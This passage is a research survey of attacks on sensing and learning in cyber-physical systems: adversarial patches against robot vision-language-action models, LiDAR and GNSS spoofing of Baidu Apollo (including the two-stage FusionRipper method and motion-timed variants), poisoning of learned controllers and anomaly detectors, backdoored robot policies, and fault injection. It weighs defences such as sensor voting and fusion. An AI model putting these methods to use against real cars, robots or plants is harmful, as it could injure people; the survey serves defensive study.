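Other attackers change the scene instead of the sensor. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested patches, patterns designed to mislead a network when they appear in the picture. With one patch, designed on a single set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 0 to 7 per cent of attempts across four sets, and π0 in 8 to 40 per cent. Adding a second robot arm to the picture had a similar effect on OpenVLA, while π0 still succeeded in 25 to 61 per cent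 of attempts. A person can easily recognise the second arm as a false cue because it does not move with the joints of the real one.

In simulations reported by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues in *AD2*, networks that drive cars directly from sensor data also had driving scores up to 99 per cent lower when exposed to sound, interference and ghost objects.

### When learned components resist false data

A learned component can also make an attack harder. LiDAR spoofing was already known in 2019, but nobody had shown that false points would make a self-driving car's object detector report an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested this on Baidu's Apollo in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They recorded false points from a real LiDAR indoors and added them to road data that Baidu had collected in California.

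The researchers first replayed the recorded points unchanged, then placed them at 100 different angles around the car, and then generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each. None of these attempts made Apollo detect an obstacle. The recorded points covered only 8 degrees of the view, while a real car nearby covers a much wider angle and can return about a thousand points. Apollo's network had learned what vehicles look like, and a small cluster of points did not resemble one. A simple rule that braked for any cluster of points in the lane might have been easier to fool.

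The attack succeeded once the researchers tailored it to the network. Apollo divides the road into a grid seen from above and computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. The network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. With full access to the software, the researchers adjusted the angle, distance and height of the false points to raise those probabilities. A standard search often got stuck on poor solutions, so they started it from many positions. With 60 points, which their equipment could inject reliably, the attack created a false obstacle just ahead of the car in about 75 per cent of the recorded frames.

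Much of the phantom obstacle came from the network's processing. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle containing 283 points. This happened because the view from above discards most information about height, and the software grouped ordinary reflections from the road with the false points. The learned detector blocked a crude attack but failed to stop one that used far fewer points than a real car would return.

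The crude attack failed partly because the equipment of 2019 was limited. Sato and colleagues could later inject enough points into the same model of LiDAR to draw the outline of a car, and they needed no knowledge of the network to do it. Learned perception is a weaker obstacle to an attacker who can closely imitate the real object.

### Learned and classical controllers compared

No published study seems to have given the same false data to a learned and a classical controller doing the same job. The closest test is part of *LIBERO-RIG*, a robustness benchmark by Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026). They changed the cameras, calibration and other hardware of a simulated robot arm and measured how often VLA models still completed their tasks.

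In the simulated robot, the VLA model chooses how the hand should move, and a conventional controller turns that choice into joint movements. Both receive the arm's position. When the researchers added random errors to the position reported to the models, the average success rate across eight models stayed at 93 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT kept its usual 97 per cent success rate on one set of tasks even when it received completely false positions. But when the researchers added errors of 2 cm to the position used by the conventional controller, the success rate fell from 96 to 47 per cent.

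Here the neural network tolerated false data far better than the conventional controller did. But the network also had camera images of the arm, while the conventional controller had no other source for the arm's position. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a second source than for the value of learning. When the researchers instead moved the main camera, which the models depended on, average success fell by nearly half.

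The errors in this benchmark were also random or fixed in advance, not designed to mislead the network. In Fan and colleagues' tests, policies that tolerated random errors failed under errors of the same size chosen to mislead them. A fair comparison would give a learned and a classical controller the same sensors and let an attacker design the worst false data for each.

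## What happens when the corrupted data also train the system?

When an attacker stops sending false observations to a fixed policy, the policy behaves normally again because the attack never changed it. This is no longer true if the system learns from stored observations. Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or update a model. The attacker can falsify sensor readings while the system is recording them or edit the stored records later. Either way, the error ends up in the model's parameters, where it can affect decisions long after the attack has ended.

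### A pump that looks too weak

Let x be the error in the tank's level, in centimetres above the target, and u the amount of water the pump adds or removes. The level follows x' = x + bu. The true value of b is 1, so one unit of water raises the level by one centimetre. The controller estimates b from past records by dividing each recorded rise by the amount pumped. It then uses u = −x/b̂, where b̂ is the estimate, which would remove the whole error in one step if b̂ were correct. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

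x' = (1 − b/b̂)x

Suppose falsified records show a rise of only 0.4 cm per unit of water. The estimate b̂ is then 0.4, the controller pumps 2.5 times the correct amount, and each step multiplies the error by −1.5. An error of 10 cm becomes −15 cm, then 22.5 cm, and after six steps it would be 114 cm. The rim is 80 cm above the target, so the tank overflows.

Any estimate below 0.5 makes the error grow in this way. At exactly 0.5, the level swings back and forth by the same amount forever, and between 0.5 and 1 it overshoots but settles. An estimate that is too high only slows the controller down, so an attacker who wants to destabilise the tank must make the pump look weaker than it is.

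The harm may begin only when the attack stops. Suppose the attacker makes the sensor report 0.4 times the true error, both during learning and afterwards. The false reading and the false estimate then cancel, since u = −0.4x/0.4 = −x, and the tank works as intended. Once the sensor reports correct values again, the level starts to swing.

### Choosing what the controller learns

King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, studied this kind of attack on a linear-quadratic controller, which minimizes a weighted sum of squared state errors and squared control actions. If the system matrices A and B are known, a standard equation gives the best gain K for the rule u = Kx. Here the learner has only a batch of recorded states and actions, so it uses them to estimate A and B and then computes K.

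The attacker picks a harmful gain K† and replaces each recorded state x_k with a false one, x†_k. The attacker's problem is to minimise

Σ ‖x†_k − x_k‖²

while ensuring that the learner computes K†. The sum is the cost of the attack, because larger changes to the records are easier to notice. The attacker leaves the recorded actions alone but must know exactly how the learner works. An earlier attack, in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), changed the recorded rewards instead of the states.

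King and colleagues could not solve this problem directly, so they split it into two steps. They first searched for the matrix closest to the estimated A that would make K† the best gain. They then simulated a plant with that matrix, using the genuine actions, to produce the false states. The false records therefore fit a linear model well.

King and colleagues tested the attack in two simulations. In a system with random parameters, the learner computed almost exactly the gain the attacker wanted, and the system took much longer to settle. In a model of a car's suspension, the attacker aimed for the gain that would suit a much softer spring, and the car took slightly longer to come to rest. Neither system became unstable. They do not report the total change to the records, but the matrices give a rough idea of it. No entry of the suspension's matrix moved by more than 0.2, while one entry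 in the random system went from 0.11 to 2.57, so the more harmful attack probably needed a much larger distortion.

An attacker can destabilise a system without knowing how engineers will design its controller. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved this for controllers of the form u = Kx. Their attack changes the recorded states so that the plant appears to have δ added to every diagonal entry of A. With δ = −2, the tank's records would describe the plant x' = −x + u, which is stable only if K is between 0 and 2. But the real tank multiplies its error by 1 + K, which is more than 1 for any K in that range, so every gain that looks safe makes the real tank unstable. With smaller shifts, some gains stabilise both plants.

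The attacker risks detection because the false data look odd. In a simulated chemical reactor, the false states grew exponentially and differed clearly from the true ones within a few time steps. They would still pass a check for fit to a linear model, but an engineer who plotted them might become suspicious. Attacks that only worsen performance can be subtler. In experiments reported in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), changes of very low amplitude made controllers significantly less efficient.

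### Detectors that learn to accept an attack

Operators often retrain anomaly detectors because normal operation changes over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) assumes a cautious operator who retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and eventually wants it to report a false reading, such as a very low level in a full tank.

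In the simpler of their two methods, the attacker tries a false signal halfway between the last accepted one and the target. If that would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise the false data enter the next round of training, and the attacker continues from there. Each round makes the detector slightly less likely to flag the planned attack.

The researchers simulated seven attacks from the SWaT water-treatment dataset against an autoencoder. This poisoning method hid all seven when the autoencoder examined two time steps at once, and six when it examined 10 to 30. One of those six took up to 39 batches of false data. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. The attacker in these tests knew the detector's parameters and training schedule.

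Earlier the same year, Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Both studies used the same two types of poisoning method, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how the detector and the test are set up.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on their share of the training data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analysed a detector that raises an alarm when a data point lies too far from the mean of its training data. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the average shift of the mean cannot exceed a limit proportional to ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. The limit for a 5 per cent share is one nineteenth of the limit for a 50 per cent share. This result offers less protection when an attacker has captured a sensor, because the attacker then supplies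 all of its new readings. Keeping older, genuine data in the training set would reduce the attacker's share.

Poisoning can also happen through carelessness, for example if someone exports an archive that includes an attack and labels it as normal operation. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT after adding attack readings to the normal training data or noise to some normal readings. The amounts ranged from 1 to 10 per cent of the original training set. The table shows six of the detectors.

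| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network for sequences) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder had the best score with clean data, but adding 1 per cent of randomly chosen attack readings to the training data halved its score. Detectors that rely on nearest neighbours were affected most, since a few stored attack readings are enough to make similar ones look normal. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a few bad readings change it little. Noise had little effect on any detector. The added readings came from the same attacks that the researchers used for testing, so the results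 are weaker evidence of how well a contaminated detector would catch a new kind of attack.

### Backdoors in robot policies

A backdoored policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put such a policy on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and LiDAR. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the planted responses were to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle.

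They trained the policy in simulation and inserted pictures of the patch into 5 per cent of the training steps, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. They chose steps where the outcome was much better or worse than expected, since these had the most influence on learning. A generative model varied the patch's appearance so that the policy would respond to it under different conditions.

The patch triggered the planted behaviour in 83.5 per cent of trials on the real robot, compared with 21 to 57 per cent for three earlier methods. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean policy. The attack's success rate fell to 43.4 per cent when a single fixed pattern replaced the varied patches.

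Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only alter camera images in the training data, but their training procedure includes an extra step that pushes the policy directly towards the planted action whenever the patch is visible. An attacker who could only falsify sensor records could not add that step, so the experiment is better evidence of what a dishonest supplier of robot policies could do than of what poisoning through sensors could do.

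### Hardware faults during learning

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that, in its basic version, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every action, it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (r + γ × best value in the next state)

Here r is the reward, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount for later rewards. If α is 0.1, each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value, so a finite error in one entry shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size after 44 updates. An infinite value never shrinks, and it can spread to other entries because each update uses the best value from the next state.

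In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) created such values by briefly disturbing the supply voltage of a microcontroller that was learning to run a simulated traffic light. One infinite value eventually corrupted about 20 of the table's 512 entries. The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 to 19,500 seconds and did not recover during a run of 100 episodes.

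This attack requires physical access to the device and does not involve its sensors. In the experiment, the microcontroller also signalled when the vulnerable calculation began, which one in normal use would not do. But the results show how long a single error can last in a system that keeps learning.

Finite errors can also persist. In a navigation task, the researchers replaced the table with a formula in which each weight affected only one state and action. The policy recovered from all 23 finite errors that had changed it. When each weight affected many states, the policy recovered from only 26 of 56 errors within 600 episodes, although the map and the learning rate were also different.

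The researchers kept three copies of the traffic controller's table and took a vote after each update, which corrected all 72 faults they produced. Another 128 attempts halted the device. The vote would not correct a false reward, because all three copies use the same reward.

### How often controllers learn from operating data

No overall count of such controllers seems to exist. *Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, and says that many still use fixed policies even when they have reliable feedback. Its examples of feedback, such as click-through rates and revenue, come from online services rather than physical machines.

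Some AI systems that control physical equipment retrain on the data they collect. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describes live trials at two sites that lasted about three months each and saved about 9 and 13 per cent of energy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller's model retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so a day of falsified data would have stayed in the training set. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that send their experience to a shared learner, which periodically sends all of them an updated policy. False data from one robot could therefore affect the others.

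The evidence of deliberate poisoning described here comes from simulations, recorded data and laboratory hardware, not from incidents in service. Governments already treat it as a risk to industrial plants. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists data poisoning as a threat, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*. The guidance also warns that models of industrial processes can drift over time. Poisoning can happen without an attacker, since a degrading sensor may feed misleading observations into the learning process, as *Position* points out. If the original records are gone, investigators may struggle to tell a poisoned controller from one that engineers trained badly.

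## Does combining several sensors protect the system?

A controller with only one level sensor has nothing to compare a false reading with. With two sensors, it can detect a conflict but not tell which one is wrong, and a third sensor can resolve this. Suppose the water tank has three level sensors and the true level is 2.0 m. If an attacker makes one of them report 1.0 m, the middle value is still 2.0 m, however large the error becomes.

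Averaging the three readings gives weaker protection. The average would be 1.67 m, so the controller would add water until the level reached 2.33 m. That is below the 2.8 m rim, but an attacker who lowered one sensor's reading by more than 2.4 m would still make the tank overflow.

Sensors that work on different principles are especially hard to falsify together. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) compares a gyroscope with a magnetometer, an electronic compass, since both register how a device turns. Sound can disturb only the gyroscope, and a magnetic field can disturb only the magnetometer. Comparing them can also expose a replay attack, because a genuine recording from one sensor will not match the other's current readings. Using two different types of motion sensor also helps because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, they usually resonate at different frequencies.

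### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Fawzi and colleagues showed that if an attacker can falsify any q sensors in a linear system, the controller can recover the true state only if the readings would still determine it after any 2q sensors were removed. Tolerating the removal of only q sensors is not enough, because the controller does not know which sensors are false. For example, if two of four level sensors read 2.0 m and the other two read 1.0 m, the controller cannot tell which pair is false.

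In the notation of the closed loop, where A describes how the state changes and C what the sensors measure, the condition is:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

The vector z is the difference between two possible states. Cz is the resulting difference in the readings now, and CAz is the difference one step later. "Supp" is the set of sensors whose readings differ, and the left side counts them over T steps. Any two states must therefore produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If they differ on only 2q, an attacker can make half of those sensors report the values for the wrong state, so that the readings fit both states equally well.

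Combining sensors therefore protects the system only if fewer than half of them are falsified. A system with three or four sensors can tolerate at most one false sensor, and a system with five can tolerate two. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach this maximum, but "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. Sensors on real machines measure only particular quantities, so these machines may tolerate fewer false sensors.

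Suppose a car has a GNSS receiver, a LiDAR system that computes its position from a map, and a wheel-speed sensor. If the GNSS position is three metres ahead of the LiDAR position, the measured speed is consistent with both. Two states that differ only in position produce different readings on only two sensors, GNSS and LiDAR, but the condition for q = 1 requires more than two. The three sensors are therefore not enough to identify a single false position reading. A trusted starting position would help until the errors accumulated from integrating the speed became too large.

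Even when the condition holds, finding the false sensors can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations grows very fast. A quicker method is to find the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three level sensors this gives the middle value, though in other systems it may tolerate fewer false sensors. Changing the controller does not avoid the basic limit, because Fawzi and colleagues showed that if some controller can keep the system stable despite the attack, the state can also be recovered.

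Their model leaves out measurement noise and assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real readings are noisy, so a vote among sensors can fail to reject a false value that falls within the normal range of noise.

### Weighting instead of voting

Cars and drones generally use sensor fusion rather than voting. Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate, usually with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to precise sensors. Suppose three sensors measure the same position and their noise has variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. Weighting them in inverse proportion to their variances gives weights of one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. A false error of 3 m in one of the less precise sensors then moves the combined estimate by 0.5 m, while the same error in the most precise sensor moves it by 2 m.

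An attacker therefore has good reason to target the most accurate sensor. *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015) proves this for a Kalman filter that does not account for the attack, when the attacker adds independent random noise of limited total power to the sensors. The attacker does the most harm by putting all of the added noise into the sensor that normally has the least noise.

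To keep out wild readings, many fusion systems apply the chi-squared test to each measurement and discard those that fail. This filter on the input is called a gate. A common threshold is 3.841, which rejects 5 per cent of genuine readings if the model is right. With P and R again the variances of the prediction and the sensor's noise, the largest false residual that passes is √(3.841(P + R)). Multiplying it by the gain K gives the largest error that one false reading can cause:

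largest error = P√(3.841/(P + R))

A larger P widens the gate and increases the weight of any reading that passes through it. The table shows the effect of one false reading followed by one genuine reading from a second sensor. Both sensors have R = 1, and uncertainty does not grow between the readings.

| | Confident filter (P = 1) | Uncertain filter (P = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the false reading (K) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
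| Largest false residual that passes the gate | 2.77 | 4.38 |
| Error in the estimate afterwards | 1.39 | 3.51 |
| Variance of the estimate afterwards | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest residual the gate now accepts from the second sensor | 2.40 | 2.63 |
| Effect of the genuine reading | Error falls to 0.92 | None, because the gate rejects it |

In the uncertain filter, the false reading moves the estimate so far that the genuine reading looks like the outlier. The filter's estimated uncertainty also shrinks, because it treats the false reading as new information. The gate then rejects the genuine reading, which would have corrected the attacker's error.

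A sensor can also dominate because the others measure something else. Drones estimate their tilt and heading from a gyroscope, which measures rotation, an accelerometer, which indicates which way is down, and a magnetometer, which indicates north. Few of these sensors can therefore check any one angle. Nashimoto and colleagues attacked this kind of estimation, and according to Xiao and colleagues, they could change the fused result by falsifying a single dominant sensor. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* concludes that fusion stops simple signal injection but not a well-designed false input. Position estimates have a similar weakness. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) explains that in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, a biased GNSS reading can gradually pull the fused estimate away from the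 true state.

### FusionRipper

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a takeover can happen in a well-engineered system, the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo, which was then running self-driving taxis in China. The software receives a GNSS position once a second, a LiDAR position five times a second, and acceleration and rotation data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU) 200 times a second. Its position estimate is normally accurate to about 5 cm.

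In such cars, the perception software detects obstacles, while the localisation software keeps the car in its lane. If the estimated position drifts to the right, the car steers left by the same amount, just as the tank's level moved opposite to the sensor error. On a local road, a sideways error of about 0.9 m takes the car off the road, and an error of 2.4 m puts it in the oncoming lane. On a highway, the distances are 1.9 and 2.9 m.

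The researchers first looked for the greatest harm that GNSS spoofing could do. They divided a four-minute recording from a drive in California into overlapping ten-second windows and searched, step by step, for the false positions that moved the estimate furthest. In 71 per cent of the windows, fusion kept the shift below 50 cm even against these positions. The first false position typically moved the estimate very little (at most 6 cm in one analysis), and five LiDAR positions then corrected the estimate before the next false one arrived.

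In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 m. It grew exponentially until the gate rejected the LiDAR positions, after which the spoofed GNSS signal controlled the estimate. On artificial data without noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm, so ordinary sensor noise seems to make these takeovers possible. They were most strongly associated with high initial uncertainty in the filter and high uncertainty in the LiDAR position, conditions under which the filter gives GNSS more weight.

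An attacker outside the car cannot see these uncertainties, so the FusionRipper attack starts by adding a small constant error to the GNSS position while the attacker follows the car. If the car drifts noticeably towards the edge of its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker then increases the error exponentially. On the Apollo recording, with up to two minutes for each attempt, both stages were necessary.

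| Method | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing error only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| FusionRipper (both stages) | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The researchers also tested five recordings from South Korea. Across all six recordings, FusionRipper succeeded from at least 97 per cent of starting points when the aim was to push the car off the road, and from at least 91.3 per cent when the aim was to push it into the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. The Korean recordings lacked the map that the LiDAR software needs, so the researchers gave the filter the true position instead, which should have made the attack harder.

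These rates are for an attacker who already knows the best settings for each recording, which differed across all six. When the researchers chose settings with a procedure that an attacker could complete beforehand in at most half a day, the success rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. The researchers altered recorded data and did not transmit a false signal to a moving car. Adding realistic errors to the spoofed position changed the success rate by less than 4 per cent, and so did letting the simulated car steer in response.

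The attack succeeded every time against two other fusion systems, but random false positions also pushed them off the road in more than 95 per cent of attempts. Those systems were accurate only to within 1 to 2 m, so the results are weak evidence about commercial cars. The researchers told 29 companies about the weakness before publication. By early 2021, 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix, according to Synced (2021), a technology news site.

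### How the car's motion affects the attack

Shen and colleagues found no clear link between takeovers and the IMU's readings, which suggested that the car's motion mattered little. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *The Ghost Navigator*. They built their own fusion filter and fed it noise-free data, so any change in its behaviour had to come from the motion.

The filter gave GNSS more weight as the car accelerated harder. One likely reason is that, under acceleration, an error in the estimated heading makes the filter assign part of the change in speed to the wrong direction. This increases the uncertainty of its position estimate, and therefore the weight it gives GNSS. According to the website summary for *The Ghost Navigator*, the weight falls when the car stands still or slows down. Higher cruising speeds also increased the sideways error that a given false signal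 caused. When the researchers removed GNSS speed measurements from the filter and left only positions, the error no longer depended on acceleration.

An attacker outside the car can observe its acceleration but not the filter's uncertainty. The attacker can also make the car accelerate by braking in front of it, which forces it to slow down and then speed up again. The new attack therefore skips FusionRipper's probing stage and begins when the car accelerates or cruises at speed.

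The researchers used recorded data to compare the two attacks on Apollo's software. To make the test more realistic, they added position and timing errors three times as large as they expected in practice.

| | FusionRipper | Attack timed by motion |
|---|---|---|
| Success, off the road | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Success, into the oncoming lane | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean time, off the road | 20.2 s | 16.6 s |
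| Mean time, into the oncoming lane | 24.5 s | 21.8 s |

The durations also varied much less, with the standard deviation for pushing the car off the road falling from 12.3 to 3.6 seconds. But FusionRipper started at random points on the route, while the new attack started only during six chosen phases of acceleration or steady driving. The comparison therefore shows the value of good timing more than a general advantage for the new attack at any moment. FusionRipper's success rate was also far below the 98 per cent in the original study, which suggests that large errors in the spoofed signal affect whether the attack succeeds.

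Zhang and colleagues then drove a small autonomous vehicle running Apollo's software at 1 to 4 metres per second, and false positions made it hit the kerb on a straight and in a turn. For legal reasons, they inserted these positions into the data instead of transmitting them by radio. The test confirms that the steering follows a corrupted estimate, but does not show that a GNSS receiver in a moving car would accept the false signal. The vehicle could not exceed 4.5 metres per second, so the evidence for the effect at highway speed comes from simulation.

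Both studies treat LiDAR as the genuine source that corrects GNSS, but *SLAMSpoof* showed that LiDAR localisation can also be spoofed. Even a crude LiDAR attack might help a GNSS spoofer if it made the LiDAR position less certain and so reduced its weight in the combined position estimate.

### Attacks across several kinds of sensor

Self-driving cars also combine cameras, LiDAR and radar to detect objects. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on perception and related systems. Only seven, including FusionRipper, targeted systems that combine sensors. Three of these interfered with a single type of sensor, and four with more than one.

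Interfering with one type of sensor can be enough to fool the system if the false data agree with what the other sensors can check. The review cites "frustum attacks" on systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. A frustum is the wedge of space that appears within a rectangle in the camera's image. A single camera estimates distance poorly, so false LiDAR points at different depths within the wedge can all match the same image of a real car.

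A specially made object can instead affect several sensors at once. One study in the review presents objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. The attacker does not need to synchronise separate transmitters, because every sensor observes the same object. This also weakens the assumption that sensors based on different physical principles are difficult to attack simultaneously.

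Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence about fusion because the researchers show only one example and inserted the data digitally. The detector they name, PointPillars, also normally uses only LiDAR points, so the image may not have affected the result.

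Only 15 of the 48 studies in the review included real-world tests. Researchers who successfully attack a single sensor often recommend sensor fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would stop their attack. The small number of attacks on fused systems is therefore poor evidence that they are safe, especially since attacking several sensors requires expensive equipment and access to commercial software.

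### Shared parts that defeat redundancy

The 2q condition depends on how many sensors an attacker can falsify at once. If the sensors share a part, an attacker who could otherwise falsify only one can falsify all of them through that part. The loose pipe at Taum Sauk had the same effect by accident.

Interference can also corrupt several sensors at once if they share a power supply. Xiao and colleagues rate redundant sensors as ineffective against interference that travels through power or ground cables, because it can reach every sensor on the circuit. Three identical sensors with a common supply may then report similar errors, and a vote among them would accept the false value.

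The network can also be a common cause, because falsified links count towards q. If three sensors send their readings through one switch and an intruder controls that switch, q is three, even though each sensor works correctly. Separate links would restore the protection only if the intruder could not reach them all.

Fusion software also relies on timestamps, which are easy to overlook. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues built uses GNSS time as the reference for LiDAR and motion data. In a vehicle designed this way, a false GNSS time could misalign data from sensors that the attacker did not target. The result could resemble the delayed LiDAR frames that made object detectors misplace moving cars.

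Removing common causes of failure takes money and space. Xiao and colleagues note that adding motion sensors to a drone means changing its circuit board and flight software. They suggest a cheaper design that places several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one of them unaffected. This accelerometer would resist sound better, but its elements would still share a power supply and a data connection.

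## When does a false reading cause physical harm?

A false value that gets past the checks and the fusion software causes physical harm only if it changes what the machine does for long enough. Suppose a ghost obstacle appears in a single LiDAR frame and a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared until the next frame, a tenth of a second later, shows a clear road. The car slows by less than 2 km/h. If the ghost lasts two seconds, the car slows by 36 km/h, and the driver behind may run into it.

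Most self-driving software would not brake for an object detected in only one frame, because the tracking module usually requires several detections before it accepts a new object. It also keeps a known object through a few missed detections. Suppose it drops a real car only after five missed frames in a row. If each frame is independent, an attack that hides the car in 90 per cent of frames will hide it throughout any given five frames 59 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for an attack that works in half the frames.

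### Fooling a component and fooling the car

Many researchers measure an attack by how often it fools one component, such as the object detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that every earlier study of physical attacks that hide objects from a detector had used only this kind of measure. The same group had already tested two well-known attacks of this kind in a complete driving loop in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022), and neither affected the car's behaviour at speeds common on roads with stop signs.

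Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute the failure of attacks to affect the whole vehicle largely to designs that ignore its physical properties, such as how hard it can brake and where its sensors sit. A detector that misses a stop sign at 50 metres but finds it at 20 has failed a component test, but a car travelling at 40 km/h can still stop in time because it needs only about 9 metres to brake. Of 1,125 candidate papers, they found only 21 that followed an attack through to a failure of the whole vehicle.

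Attackers face a similar gap. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* that an attacker changes something in the physical world rather than the network's input, and has to make that physical change produce the intended input.

### Following an error through the system

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and maps the attacks as "system error propagation graphs". The nodes are the attack, the errors it causes inside the system and the physical result. The arrows between them are labelled with conditions, such as "LiDAR dominates the fusion". Each error is also rated for its precision (how closely the attacker controls it), its continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and its distance from the vehicle. For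 example, an attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity.

The graphs organise expert judgement and do not calculate probabilities. Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen other specialists each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

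One LiDAR attack in the survey is meant to make a car brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist. In the obvious version, false points make the detector register a vehicle just ahead, and the planning software brakes. The false vehicle must be very close to force an immediate reaction, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to create one within 5 metres against a modern LiDAR and a robust detector.

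The attacker can instead exploit the software that predicts where other vehicles are going, without placing any points near the car. Suppose the ghost is 30 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to one side, drifting towards the car's lane at 1 metre per second, and the car is gaining on it at 10 metres per second. The ghost is not yet an obstacle, but in 2.5 seconds it would be in the lane and only 5 metres ahead, so the planner may brake now.

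This version needs a ghost that persists and moves smoothly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say existing spoofing techniques can achieve this, but elsewhere in the survey they treat such attacks as future work, so this attack is better read as a plausible threat than a demonstrated one. In the closest physical test they cite, researchers placed objects around a parked car instead of using a laser. The objects distorted the LiDAR detections enough that the prediction software predicted the car would move, and the approaching vehicle braked hard to give way.

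### What an error needs in order to do harm

How long a false reading lasts matters because many parts of the system correct brief faults. Hiding an object or causing a false lane change requires success in frame after frame. In one study cited in the survey, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

Errors about distant objects rarely force the car to react, but nearby objects are harder to fake or hide because they fill more of a camera image and return more LiDAR points. One attack with physical objects hid an obstacle from certain LiDARs at 5 metres and became less effective as the obstacle got closer.

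Many errors also cause harm only in certain traffic situations. A misread sign, a slow detection or a wrong prediction matters only if, for example, another car is crossing at that moment, so an attacker has to find or arrange such a situation. By contrast, a phantom obstacle straight ahead, a hidden real obstacle or a wrong position obviously affects driving.

Researchers often test attacks on a connected detector, tracker and predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car, but real software has extra rules. Earlier studies attacked a neural predictor that Baidu's Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths trajectories and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. The attack on the parked car would therefore probably fail against Apollo. The survey lists 59 attacks on detection or localisation, only four of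 which had been tested with sensor fusion.

Later modules can also make a small error worse, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed in three experiments on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset.

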